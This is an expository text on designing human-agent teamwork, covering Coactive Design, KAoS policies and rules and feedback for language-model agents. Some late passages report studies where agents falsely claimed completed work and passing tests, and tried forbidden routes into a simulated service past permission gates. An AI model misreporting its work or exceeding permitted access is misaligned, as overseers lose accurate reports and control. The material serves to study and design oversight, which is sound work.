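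Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis describes a robot that shows how such support can work. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it couldn't always tell whether something in its path was passable. When unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer and asked whether it could drive through. If nobody answered in time, it decided for itself. A designer who simply assigned navigation to the robot would be right about who does the task, but would have no reason to give the robot a way to ask for help.

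*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a longer paper with the same title as the 2010 one, distinguishes required ("hard") dependence from helpful ("soft") dependence. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds requires help with anything heavier. A colleague who says "Watch your step" or mentions running late is being helpful, but the work could go on without the remark. The group's impression is that handling soft dependence well often separates great teams from good ones, though the paper has no data on this.

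For support to work, one party must also be able to give help and the other must be able to use it. A person can help a robot navigate only if the robot's navigation software accepts outside guidance, which engineers may find hard to add later if they wrote the software to work alone.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two characteristics that designers need to build in from the start. Observability is how well others can see what a party is doing and what state it is in. Christoffersen and Woods also included seeing what a machine will do next. Directability is how easily others can redirect a party while it works.

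Coactive Design's third requirement is predictability, which is how well others can tell what a party will do next. Treating this as a separate requirement is useful because a display can show a party's current state without showing what it will do next. For example, live video of a robot's arm shows where the arm is but not where it is about to go.

All three apply in both directions, so an agent also has to notice what people are doing and allow for what they are likely to do next. Johnson and colleagues don't recommend maximising any of them, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Designers should provide enough of each for the kinds of support they have decided to allow.

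### How the analysis works

The method produces a table, which the designer fills in and keeps revising:

1. Break the task into steps.
2. List the capacities that each step needs. These can be knowledge, skills, the ability to sense something, or resources such as time and battery power.
3. List the possible arrangements, such as the agent doing the step with the person's support, or the person doing it with the agent's.
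4. Rate each party in each arrangement.
5. Find the required dependences, where the performer can't manage alone, and the helpful ones, where support would make the work faster or more reliable.
6. Decide which dependences to support, and write down who has to be able to observe, predict and direct what.
7. Design something that meets those requirements, then go through the table again to see what it has changed.

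The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for the performer and the supporter:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The last step is necessary because meeting one need can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but the person now needs a way to control where the dog goes.

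### An illustration: checking invoices

The following example and its ratings are invented. A company uses a language-model agent to check suppliers' invoices against orders and delivery records. The agent works with the clerk responsible for payments. In the first design, the agent works overnight, and at nine in the morning the clerk finds a list of 200 invoices and a button that approves them all.

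| Step | Capacity needed | Agent as performer | Clerk's support | Clerk as performer | Agent's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the invoice | Reading poor scans | Not fully reliable | More reliable | Able | More efficient |
| Find the order | Searching the records | Able | None | Able | More efficient |
| Confirm delivery | Knowing what reached the warehouse | Partly able: sees only recorded deliveries | Required: can phone the warehouse | Able | More efficient |
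| Explain a price difference | Knowing what staff agreed with the supplier | Partly able: sees only written agreements | Required: knows whom to ask | Not fully reliable | More reliable: finds past cases |
| Approve payment | Authority to spend | Unable | Required: has to take over | Able | More reliable: lists open questions |

Authority isn't an ability, but as long as the clerk holds it, the agent depends on the clerk.

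The row on price differences shows that the first design relies on the clerk's authority without making use of what the clerk knows. Suppose an invoice is £40 higher than the order because a manager agreed by phone to pay for faster delivery. The agent, working overnight, has no information about the call, so it picks the most likely explanation and puts the invoice on the list, where the clerk sees it among 199 others. The same problem arises with missing deliveries.

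The table therefore forces a change. The agent now sets aside the invoices it can't settle, perhaps 12 of the 200, and carries on with the rest. In the morning the clerk deals with those 12 before approving anything. The new design has to meet these requirements:

| Step | What the clerk has to see | What the clerk has to be able to predict | What the clerk has to be able to direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
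| Read the invoice | The scan beside the figures the agent took from it | Which scans the agent will mark as doubtful | Correct a figure |
| Confirm delivery | Which deliveries have no record | That the agent will ask once, in the morning list | Confirm the delivery or hold the invoice |
| Explain a price difference | The invoice beside the order | That the agent will ask and not guess | Give the reason, or send the question to a colleague |
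| Approve payment | What the agent checked and what it didn't | That no money moves before approval | Approve, reject or hold each invoice |

The agent has requirements too. For example, it needs the clerk's holiday dates so that it can send its questions to someone who will answer them.

When the designer goes through the table again, a new problem appears. Once the clerk has explained the £40, the agent may apply the explanation to the supplier's later invoices, although the manager agreed to the charge only once. The clerk therefore needs to see where the agent has reused an explanation and be able to limit it to a single invoice. Like the blind person's need to control the dog, this need didn't exist until the designer solved the first problem.

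Both designs are at the same level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because in both the computer suggests payments and makes them if a person approves. The scale doesn't distinguish a clerk who can catch the £40 mistake from one who almost certainly won't. The designs differ only slightly on the Fitts list, in that the second leaves more of the judgement to the clerk.

The method has its own weaknesses. The ratings are only the designer's opinions until somebody tests them. The table also has no row for a habit that nobody has observed, such as the clerk warning the purchasing team about suppliers who keep overcharging. It doesn't show how much effort support takes, either. If the agent sets aside 80 invoices a day instead of 12, answering its questions may take longer than checking all the invoices by hand. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't deal directly with the effort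 coordination takes. They also expect that choosing mechanisms will continue to depend more on judgment than on science.

### Blocks World for Teams

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that tested the claim behind the method, that giving an agent more autonomy can harm a team if designers neglect interdependence. 24 students at Delft University of Technology played Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which a person and a software agent fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in.

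The researchers programmed the agent to remember everything it had seen and to make no mistakes, so that its errors couldn't explain the results. It reported when it had finished a task and otherwise communicated nothing. Each student played once in each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent did after one command |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A single action, such as entering a room |
| 2 | A short sequence, such as going to a room and entering it |
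| 3 | Found a block of a given colour, choosing which rooms to search, or delivered one |
| 4 | The whole job |

As the agent's autonomy increased, the students found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow and anticipate, and both trends were statistically clear. In condition 4, the players spent the most time holding blocks of the same colour, which was wasted effort because the team needed only one of each. The agent also got in the person's way at doorways far more often. Fifteen of the 24 students said the team in condition 3 performed best, while four chose condition 4. The students also most wanted to play condition 3 again, and one reason they gave was that the agent was automatic but they still had control.

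The evidence that the team got slower is much weaker. As autonomy increased, average times improved and then worsened, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues note that condition 4 was not the fastest for 20 of the 24 students (83%). But if all four conditions were equally fast, one would expect about 18, and chance would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time. The students lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment. Five were in condition 4, but three were in condition 1, where the students had the most to do.

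A bigger limitation is that the agent was equally uncommunicative in every condition. The researchers left out communication on purpose, and argue that many real systems are just as opaque. But in no condition did a fully autonomous agent announce which block it was fetching. The experiment therefore shows that autonomy without communication caused coordination problems, but not that supporting interdependence solves them. Still, a message such as "I've got the red one" would probably have prevented much of the duplicated work.

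The agent also spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the team entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as before. How busy an agent is may therefore be a poor measure of how much it helps the team.

A second experiment, reported in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' *RT4T*, looked at what players tell each other when they can talk freely. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight. The game didn't strictly require about 60% of what they said, such as where they had seen a colour or whether they had picked up a block. When the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress updates became the most common kind of message. This suggests what a good agent might report, but the experiment didn't vary the agent's autonomy or measure whether the messages helped.

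### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Johnson's group used the method in earnest in 2013, when their institute, IHMC, entered the Virtual Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran this competition for robots that could help after disasters. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot and turn on the valve. There were five versions of each task, and teams didn't know the details beforehand. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage them to make their robots autonomous.

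The IHMC team accepted the penalty for sending data and designed for an operator and a robot working together. When the team analysed the task of picking up the hose, it found that different steps needed different designs. The operator couldn't help the robot balance because of the delay, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose but the robot couldn't, so the team didn't try to automate that step. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose into place on a 3D model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan.

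The most instructive part was an attempt to automate the grasp, in which the team recorded a successful series of movements as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to. So the team made the script run step by step and show each movement in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort and write a new script. In the third version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

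During the five hose runs, the robot ran about 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the option of controlling individual joints.

IHMC came first of 26 teams with 52 points out of 60, 13 more than the runner-up. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, which fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that the team won by recovering from problems rather than avoiding them. The team later competed with a physical robot, and Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team placed first or second in all three phases.

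That record is unlikely to be luck, but the teams also differed in talent, software and experience with walking robots. IHMC didn't enter a second team without the method for comparison, and the method's inventors were the ones who judged how much it contributed. They concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The history of the grasping script is better evidence than the ranking, because the same team tried three versions of one feature and found out why the first two weren't good enough.

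### Rating a language-model agent

The IHMC team knew that its robot couldn't recognise a hose. A language-model agent is harder to rate, because it may read 49 invoices correctly and make up a figure on the fiftieth. Rating it "not fully reliable" is correct but doesn't give designers enough to work from, because the clerk can help with a doubtful scan only if the agent recognises that the scan is doubtful. Fong's robot relied on the same ability when it asked for help.

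A designer who can't count on that ability has to let the clerk see some of the invoices the agent was confident about. If the agent misreads one invoice in 50 without noticing, and the clerk checks 20 at random each week, the chance of finding at least one error is about 33% in the first week and 91% over six weeks. These checks are enough to correct the rating eventually, but far too slow to protect any particular payment, so the clerk may need to check every large invoice.

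If a better model reads scans so well that the clerk's help is no longer worth the time, the designer has to change that rating, but the agent still won't know what a manager agreed to over the phone.

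## Writing coordination rules for agents

Once designers have worked out what a person and an agent need from each other, they must express those needs in a form software can act on. Bradshaw's group wrote them as policies, which are explicit, enforceable rules that permit, forbid or require an action in a given situation. Starting in the mid-1990s, the group developed KAoS, a system for writing policies and enforcing them on software agents, robots and ordinary computer networks.

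### From an observed regularity to a rule

In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues looked to animals for ideas about what robots should signal. The biologist W. John Smith had described ten kinds of signal that nearly all vertebrates use. One kind reassures companions that an animal is still part of the group when they might doubt it, such as after a fight. Mates give these signals as they separate and, as far as they can, keep giving them while apart.

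An astronaut might have a similar doubt about the Personal Satellite Assistant, the small flying robot planned for the space station, if it moved around the cabin while the two were talking. The group therefore wrote a rule that the robot must face the person it is talking with until the conversation ends, as long as that person is within its line of sight.

To turn Smith's observation into that rule, the designers had to work out what the signal does for the animals, choose a robot action that would have the same effect, and decide when the duty begins and ends. Designers can turn observations of people at work into rules in the same way. The London Underground controllers' muttering, for example, might become a rule that an agent must show each timetable change where colleagues can see it, without asking for a reply.

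The facing rule comes from a catalogue of animal signals and from plans for a robot that no crew had worked with, so it falls short of the careful observation of work practice that Bradshaw asked for. Sierhuis and colleagues had connected KAoS to Brahms, the language for simulating work, so that designers could try out policies on simulated people first. But they listed how general teamwork policies would affect the simulated activities as an open question.

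### The parts of a policy

A KAoS policy has several parts. One of the group's published examples bars the person who issues a cheque from approving its payment, and it breaks down roughly like this:

| Part | What it specifies | In the cheque rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Whether the policy permits, forbids, requires or waives | Forbids |
| Actor | An individual, a role, a group, or everything running on a certain computer | Whoever issued the cheque |
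| Action | What the policy is about | Approving payment of that cheque |
| Situation | The circumstances in which it applies | The same person has already issued the cheque |
| Period in force | When it starts and stops applying | For example, until the finance director withdraws it |

An employee who issues a cheque may not approve it but may approve cheques issued by others, so the system has to record who issued each one. This rule, which accountants call separation of duties, makes it harder for a dishonest employee to steal money alone. It would work just as well for an agent that prepares payments to suppliers.

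KAoS has four types of policy. These examples are only illustrations:

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Permit | A team leader may give tasks to the robots in the team |
| Forbid | A robot may not enter the fuel store |
| Require | A robot has to acknowledge each request |
| Waive | A robot need not acknowledge requests while the network is overloaded |

An agent whose duty to do something is waived may still do it. Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, explain a waiver as "you are not obliged to" rather than "you are obliged not to". For example, a robot on the overloaded network may still acknowledge a request if it can.

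A duty also needs a trigger, which can be a state, such as being in a conversation, or an event, such as finishing a task. Another of the group's rules requires an agent to close a conversation after a set delay. The designer has to choose a delay that suits the work. Two minutes of silence may mean that a customer has left an online chat, but a nurse who is silent for that long may be treating a patient, and would have to start again if the agent closed the conversation. Designers can learn how long nurses usually pause by watching them work.

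Software can enforce a prohibition by blocking the forbidden action, but blocking can't make an agent carry out a duty. KAoS policies can therefore include a precedence clause, which forbids some other action until the agent has met the duty. For example, the rule that requires the flying robot to signal before moving has a clause that forbids the move until the robot has signalled, though the robot might still fail to signal.

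### One rule in operation

Bradshaw and colleagues also require that all team members be notified "in an appropriate manner" if it becomes known that the team has achieved its goal, or that the goal has become unachievable or irrelevant. This KAoS requirement expresses the duty that Cohen and Levesque derived from their theory of joint intention.

The group tried rules of this general kind outdoors. In *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008), they describe an exercise in which two people and five robots searched a cluttered Navy pier for an intruder. Policies covered acknowledging requests, notifying teammates and keeping to the chain of command. In such an exercise, the rule about goals could work as follows:

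1. The commander writes the rule by choosing from menus. KAoS translates it into a formal language that its reasoning software can process, and checks it against the policies already in force.
2. The commander splits the team in two and appoints a leader for each half. A directory records who belongs where.
3. One half corners the intruder, and its leader reports the capture. The report matches the rule's trigger.
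4. KAoS looks up who is on the team at that moment. Nobody has to rewrite the rule when a robot joins or leaves, because the rule refers to "all team members" and not to a list of names.
5. KAoS software wrapped around the robot's own control program makes the robot send the news, provided that no other policy forbids the message.
6. The other half of the team stops searching.

The third step is easy here because a person reports the capture. It would be much harder for software to recognise that the goal had become irrelevant, for instance if the supposed intruder turned out to be a dock worker who had forgotten her badge.

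### Policies, norms and plans

Other researchers tried to regulate agents with norms, which resemble the customs of a human group. Feltovich and colleagues contrast the two approaches, though they present the differences as tendencies:

| | Norms | Policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where they come from | Designers build them in, or agents adopt them after deliberating | An authority imposes them |
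| What the agent has to do | Take the norm into account when it decides | Nothing: it need not even know about the policy |
| Enforcement | Rewards and penalties afterwards | Blocking the action beforehand, where possible |
| Change | Designers settle them in advance, or agents refine them | People can change them while the system is running |

Suppose a company wants staff to ask before booking flights that cost more than £500. It could rely on a norm and reprimand people who don't ask, or it could use a policy and have the booking system reject these flights until a manager approves them.

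Policies also differ from plans because they leave an agent free to work out what to do within them. Feltovich and colleagues compare policies to the rules of the road, which help drivers avoid each other but don't tell them how to get to the station. This freedom fits Suchman's argument that nobody can settle everything in advance, as long as the designer doesn't write so many policies that they amount to a plan.

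The group kept teamwork rules outside the individual agent for several reasons. Johnson and colleagues point out that programmers often bury important limits in a robot's code, where only the developer can understand or change them. With KAoS, people can inspect a policy and immediately correct a badly behaved agent. A buggy or malicious agent can't exempt itself from the policy. Sierhuis and colleagues add that simple agents can take part in a team without built-in knowledge of teamwork, which makes them easier to build.

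These are good reasons, but they apply only to actions that the enforcement software can recognise and stop, such as a robot crossing a line on the pier. The software can't detect that a robot's report is misleading when the robot sends it on time to the right people.

### Limits of the approach

The phrase "in an appropriate manner" leaves the hardest judgment in the rule about goals unspecified. A radio message to everyone will probably do during a search, but in an operating theatre it could distract a surgeon at a critical moment. The group knew this and was working on further policies for choosing the form and timing of a message according to what the person was doing. But those policies need good information about people's activities, and the space station's official schedule showed how unreliable such information can be.

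KAoS also couldn't express common ground. A policy can require an agent to send a message but can't require the recipient to understand it as the sender meant it. Klein's associate Veronica would have complied with a rule to send Dave "the presentation", even though she left out the handouts. Bradshaw and colleagues claimed only that policies help. Everyone on a team can know about and discuss explicit policies, and the notifications these policies require give people a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

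Rules also conflict. KAoS can detect when one policy permits what another forbids, and designers can give one of them priority. Designers will find it harder to foresee when two sensible duties will require the same robot to do incompatible things. On the pier, if a robot moved out of range, the network software could oblige another robot to move and restore the connection. If that second robot also had a duty to stay and watch a doorway, the two duties would conflict only if the connection failed during its watch.

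The group handled such cases with a component called Kaa, which estimates the benefits and drawbacks of the available options and can adjust or suspend a duty. For example, if the camera fails on a robot assigned to watch for movement, the robot could use sonar or pass the duty to another robot. Kaa was meant mainly for when no competent and authorised person is available to decide. But somebody has to supply the estimates, so part of the judgment moves from readable rules into numbers that people are less likely to check.

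Feltovich and colleagues admitted that they had made limited progress on adapting rules to different circumstances, and even less on revising rules from experience. Johnson and colleagues' account of the pier exercise shows that real robots can run under such policies. It doesn't show that the policies made the team better, because it includes no comparison with the same team working without them.

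### Three kinds of rule for language-model agents

A language model can make something of an instruction to tell people "in an appropriate manner", which KAoS could not. The drawback is that nobody can be sure beforehand what the model will take the instruction to mean. Developers now teach agents most of the rules that call for judgment, and use software to enforce some of the simpler ones:

| | What it covers on coordination | How it takes effect | Who can change it |
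| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour document | When to ask, pause, report and stop | The developer uses it in training | The model's developer |
| Instruction file | Mostly a project's conventions, with some rules on reviews and approvals | The agent reads it at the start of a session | Anyone who can edit the project |
| Permission settings | Which actions need a person's approval | Software blocks the action | The user or an administrator |

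Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains how Claude should act and why, with firm rules only for a few high-stakes matters. Its guidance on coordination includes asking when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, if Claude can ask a question and keep working on something else, it should do so instead of waiting for the answer, but it should be readier to pause just before a destructive action. If it declines part of a job, it should say so and not quietly deliver something worse. If nobody seems to know that a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close. It should also not undermine people's ability to correct or stop it.

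OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The September 2025 version added a section on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers what the agent may do on the way to its goal, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to pause for approval. It must also set a time or other condition at which the agent stops unless an authorised person renews the scope. This limit is close to the KAoS rule about closing a conversation after a delay, except that the model has to apply it itself.

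In Feltovich and colleagues' terms, both documents work more like norms than policies. The model learns them and weighs them as it acts, and neither can block anything. A company has to retrain a model to change what it has learned, though the company's customers can add their own instructions at any time.

Anthropic says it consulted specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology on its document, and asked Claude models for comments. OpenAI says it compared the Model Spec with the opinions of more than 1,000 people and revised some passages. Neither company describes watching teams at work. That may not matter for a rule such as pausing before deleting files, which most engineers would think of without help, but it matters more for judging when an interruption is worthwhile, because the answer differs so much between workplaces.

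Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md sit alongside a project's code and deal mainly with that code. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 8,726 explicit instructions that an agent could act on. Of these, 43% concerned implementation details, while only 4% concerned the development process and 1% management, the two categories probably closest to coordination. A developer can add a line whenever the agent does something unhelpful, so these files may be the closest current practice has to rules based on observed work. But a line such as "never edit the schema directly" doesn't record the case that prompted it.

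Permission settings are the closest to KAoS. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a team can list actions that the agent may take, may not take or must ask about. "Ask" works like a precedence clause, since it blocks the action until a person approves it. Teams can also attach scripts that run at set points, for example to stop the agent from finishing until the tests pass. These protections work only while people leave them on. Dhuri (2026) ran four coding agents from different suppliers in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, and each had an option to turn off its permission prompts.

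### Whether agents follow written instructions

Voria and colleagues checked whether agents in real projects followed their instruction files. They compared 621 versions of the files with 6,541 commits, or saved sets of changes, that agents had made while those versions were in use. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote small programs to test whether a commit complied with each one. The study produced results for 2,053 instructions.

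Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%. On average, they complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but this average is misleading because hardly any instructions had a compliance rate near it.

Some of that split is because a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their result had to be 0% or 100%. Even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86% were at one extreme or the other.

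The test programs are a bigger worry, because only 71% of the 94 that one of the researchers examined correctly tested what they were meant to test. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file as a requirement. If a file says to give tests descriptive names, "such as test_login_fails", a faulty program might look for that exact name and report that the agent never complied, however good its names were. Other programs reported compliance when they had found nothing relevant to check. So the finding that agents ignore more than a third of instructions is quite uncertain, although measurement errors seem unlikely to explain all of it.

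For coordination, the study's main limitation is that it can test only instructions that leave a trace in the files or in the commit's description. As Voria and colleagues note, the finished code doesn't show whether an agent ran a required check. It also doesn't show whether an agent followed rules such as "ask before you change the database" or "tell the reviewer what you haven't tested". The study therefore provides good evidence that compliance is uneven, but hardly any on whether agents follow the rules that matter most to a team.

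The files do influence agents. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used a tool far more often if the file named it. Agents solved slightly more problems with files written by developers and slightly fewer with files written by a language model, and the files raised costs by about 20%. Little of the advice on writing better files has been tested. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), nobody had tested common recommendations, such as keeping the file under about 300 lines, in a controlled comparison.

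Written rules can conflict, as they did in Dhuri's experiment. Dhuri gave the four agents small programming projects, with and without a 278-word rules file. One rule required them to do exactly what the task specified. Another required them to add idempotency keys, which are labels that prevent a system from carrying out the same request twice. The tasks didn't call for these keys, and the file didn't specify which rule had priority.

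Three agents followed the task, and their scores on Dhuri's hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. In those steps, it had passed the tests it wrote itself but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

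The hidden tests reflected Dhuri's view that the task should take priority, and someone more concerned about duplicate payments might have preferred Codex CLI's choice. Dhuri also ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps came from four projects. But the clash doesn't depend on the sample size. A sentence saying which rule comes first would probably have prevented it, and a text file has no equivalent of KAoS's conflict check to warn the author that such a sentence is missing.

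Dhuri also tested whether three of the agents would do things they shouldn't, such as using a forbidden route into a simulated service. With a software gate in place, the agents tried in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked every attempt, as it was built to do. With no gate, and a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a mistake in the set-up, Dhuri never ran the rules file without the gate in those tests, so the experiment can't show whether the file alone makes a difference. But agents do sometimes try, which is reason enough to enforce a prohibition in software if breaking it would do serious harm.

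Coordination duties are harder to enforce with software. Suppose a team wants its agent to tell a colleague, Priya, whenever it changes code that her program relies on. A script can prevent the agent from finishing until it has sent Priya a message, but it can't easily check whether the message includes what she needs to know.

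## Designing feedback: what the agent reports and when

A script can make an agent send Priya a message, but somebody has to decide what it should contain and when she should get it. Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that poor feedback was the main fault behind accidents in aviation and industry that many people blamed on too much automation. In his account, automatic equipment did its job without giving operators enough information about what it was doing.

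Norman describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet, suffering heavy damage before they regained control. Norman suggests that if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

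The crew could in theory have seen the problem, because an autopilot turns the same control wheel that the pilots use. But people easily miss a slowly turning wheel. On another flight, a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft, and the pilots noticed the wheel only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman later took part in an informal re-run of that incident in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident report.

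Norman's third case, which involves no automation, is the 1979 crash of a small commuter aircraft. The first officer warned the captain that they were approaching too low. The captain didn't answer, but he rarely did, so the first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated, and possibly dead. An agent that is silent when all is well creates the same danger, because people can't tell whether it has nothing to report or has stopped working.

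Three cases and a thought experiment can't show how many accidents better feedback would have prevented. Norman also admitted that nobody knew how to build such feedback. A programmer could easily add an alert for an unusual wheel angle, but the next emergency would involve a different instrument. Giving every instrument its own alarm made things worse, and Norman cites an article titled *Why are people turning off our alarms?* Language models remove part of this obstacle because they can describe in ordinary words a situation that no programmer foresaw, but designers still have to decide what is worth describing.

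### The content of a status message

One of the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues set for designers was to make an agent's state and intentions obvious. In practice, teammates need to know what the agent is doing, why, whether it is in difficulty, how long it will be busy and what it will do next. For the invoice-checking agent described earlier, a status message could cover these points as follows:

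| What the clerk needs to know | What the message could contain | What the clerk can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it is doing | Matching March invoices from one supplier to delivery records | Leave those invoices alone |
| Why | The delivery records arrived late | Correct the reason if it is wrong |
| Whether it is in difficulty | Six deliveries have no record | Phone the warehouse |
| How long it will be busy | About 25 minutes | Decide whether to wait |
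| What it will do next | Start on the April invoices | Ask for something more urgent first |

The right-hand column is a useful test of the message. If nobody could do anything differently after reading a line, the designer can probably leave it out. The message also needs to show when the agent wrote it. Otherwise, the last message from an agent that crashed at ten o'clock will still look current at noon.

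The line about difficulties is probably the most valuable and the least dependable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of the developers surveyed said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Where possible, the designer should therefore take this line from a source other than the agent. For example, ordinary software can count the deliveries that have no record. The message should also distinguish "no problems found" from "not checked", because a blank line could mean either.

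### Deciding when to interrupt

A useful message can still do more harm than good if it arrives at the wrong time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research finding that developers take 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they are fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes if they are working on a program's architecture or security.

A notification rule in KAoS, the policy system, can deal with this with two thresholds. The agent ignores anything below the lower one, notifies a person of anything between the two, and acts on anything above the upper one. For example, an agent monitoring carbon dioxide in a spacecraft cabin would ignore a small rise after the crew exercised, tell someone about a larger one, and turn up the air scrubbers if the level became dangerous. The rule is easy to understand and enforce, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

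Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate probability thresholds for acting or asking from the benefits and drawbacks to the user. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to add an appointment to the calendar. Depending on that probability, it could open the calendar and fill in the details, ask first, or do nothing.

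The designer starts by giving each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. These values are invented:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Leave asking aside for the moment, and let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment. The expected value of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

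value of acting = *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.0

value of staying silent = *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1.0

Acting gains 0.6 if the user wants the appointment (1.0 − 0.4) and loses 1.0 if the user doesn't (1.0 − 0.0). Call the gain *B* and the loss *C*. The two options are equally good when *p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *C*, which gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Here *p*\* is 1.0 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%. LookOut should act if the probability is higher than that and stay silent if it is lower.

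The same formula can compare any two of the options. Asking instead of staying silent gains 0.5 if the user wants the appointment and loses 0.2 if not, so asking becomes worthwhile when the probability that the user wants it reaches 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 29%. Acting instead of asking gains only 0.1 if the user wants the appointment and loses 0.8 if not, so LookOut shouldn't act without asking until the probability reaches 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%. Adding the option to ask replaces the single threshold with two, and a short question is the best choice between 29% and 89%.

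The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unnecessary question does more harm if the user is concentrating on something else. If this lowers the value of an unnecessary question from 0.8 to 0.6, LookOut should stay silent until the probability reaches 44%. Designers can use the same calculation for reports by making *p* the probability that the person needs the information now.

Horvitz also tried to limit the disruption from wrong guesses. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. It also waited before offering help. Horvitz had found that people spent more time on longer emails before turning to the calendar, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted this wait to the length of the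 email.

The calculation is only as good as its probabilities and values. LookOut's probabilities came from a program that was trained on about 1,000 emails and kept learning from the user's actions. A language model can easily produce a probability, but a designer would have to check how often its 80% guesses are right. The values are even harder to get right, because people differ in how much they mind a question. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. The method also treats each question separately, although the tenth question of the morning is probably more annoying than the first. Horvitz doesn't report a comparison of people working with and without LookOut.

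### Supervising an agent alongside another job

LookOut's designers could assume that its user was at the computer, but the supervisor of a reliable agent may be in a meeting or asleep. NASA's Johnson Space Center faced this problem when it tested life-support systems for long missions.

In *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues describe a 1997 test in which a crew lived in one chamber and wheat grew in another. A control agent moved carbon dioxide from the crew to the wheat and oxygen from the wheat to the crew. For part of the test, it also sent oxygen to a waste incinerator every fourth day. The agent ran day and night for 74 days. The engineers spent six to eight hours a week looking after it, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each harvest.

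This left the engineers free to do other work while they supervised the agent from their offices. Norman later warned, in an article on self-driving cars, that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent. The NASA team concentrated on how to reach its engineers when something happened and how to summarise the situation for someone who had been doing something else, rather than on keeping the engineers watching.

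In earlier tests of a water recycling system, the engineer on duty kept the data displays open in the office and tried to check them every four hours when away. There was no automatic alert. *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* describes a liaison agent, called Ariel, later built for each engineer. Ariel selected the events that mattered to its engineer's current role. It changed an icon on the screen for new notices and could also send an email or a page. If the engineer on duty didn't respond to a fault in time, planning software gave the job to a backup and notified both of them.

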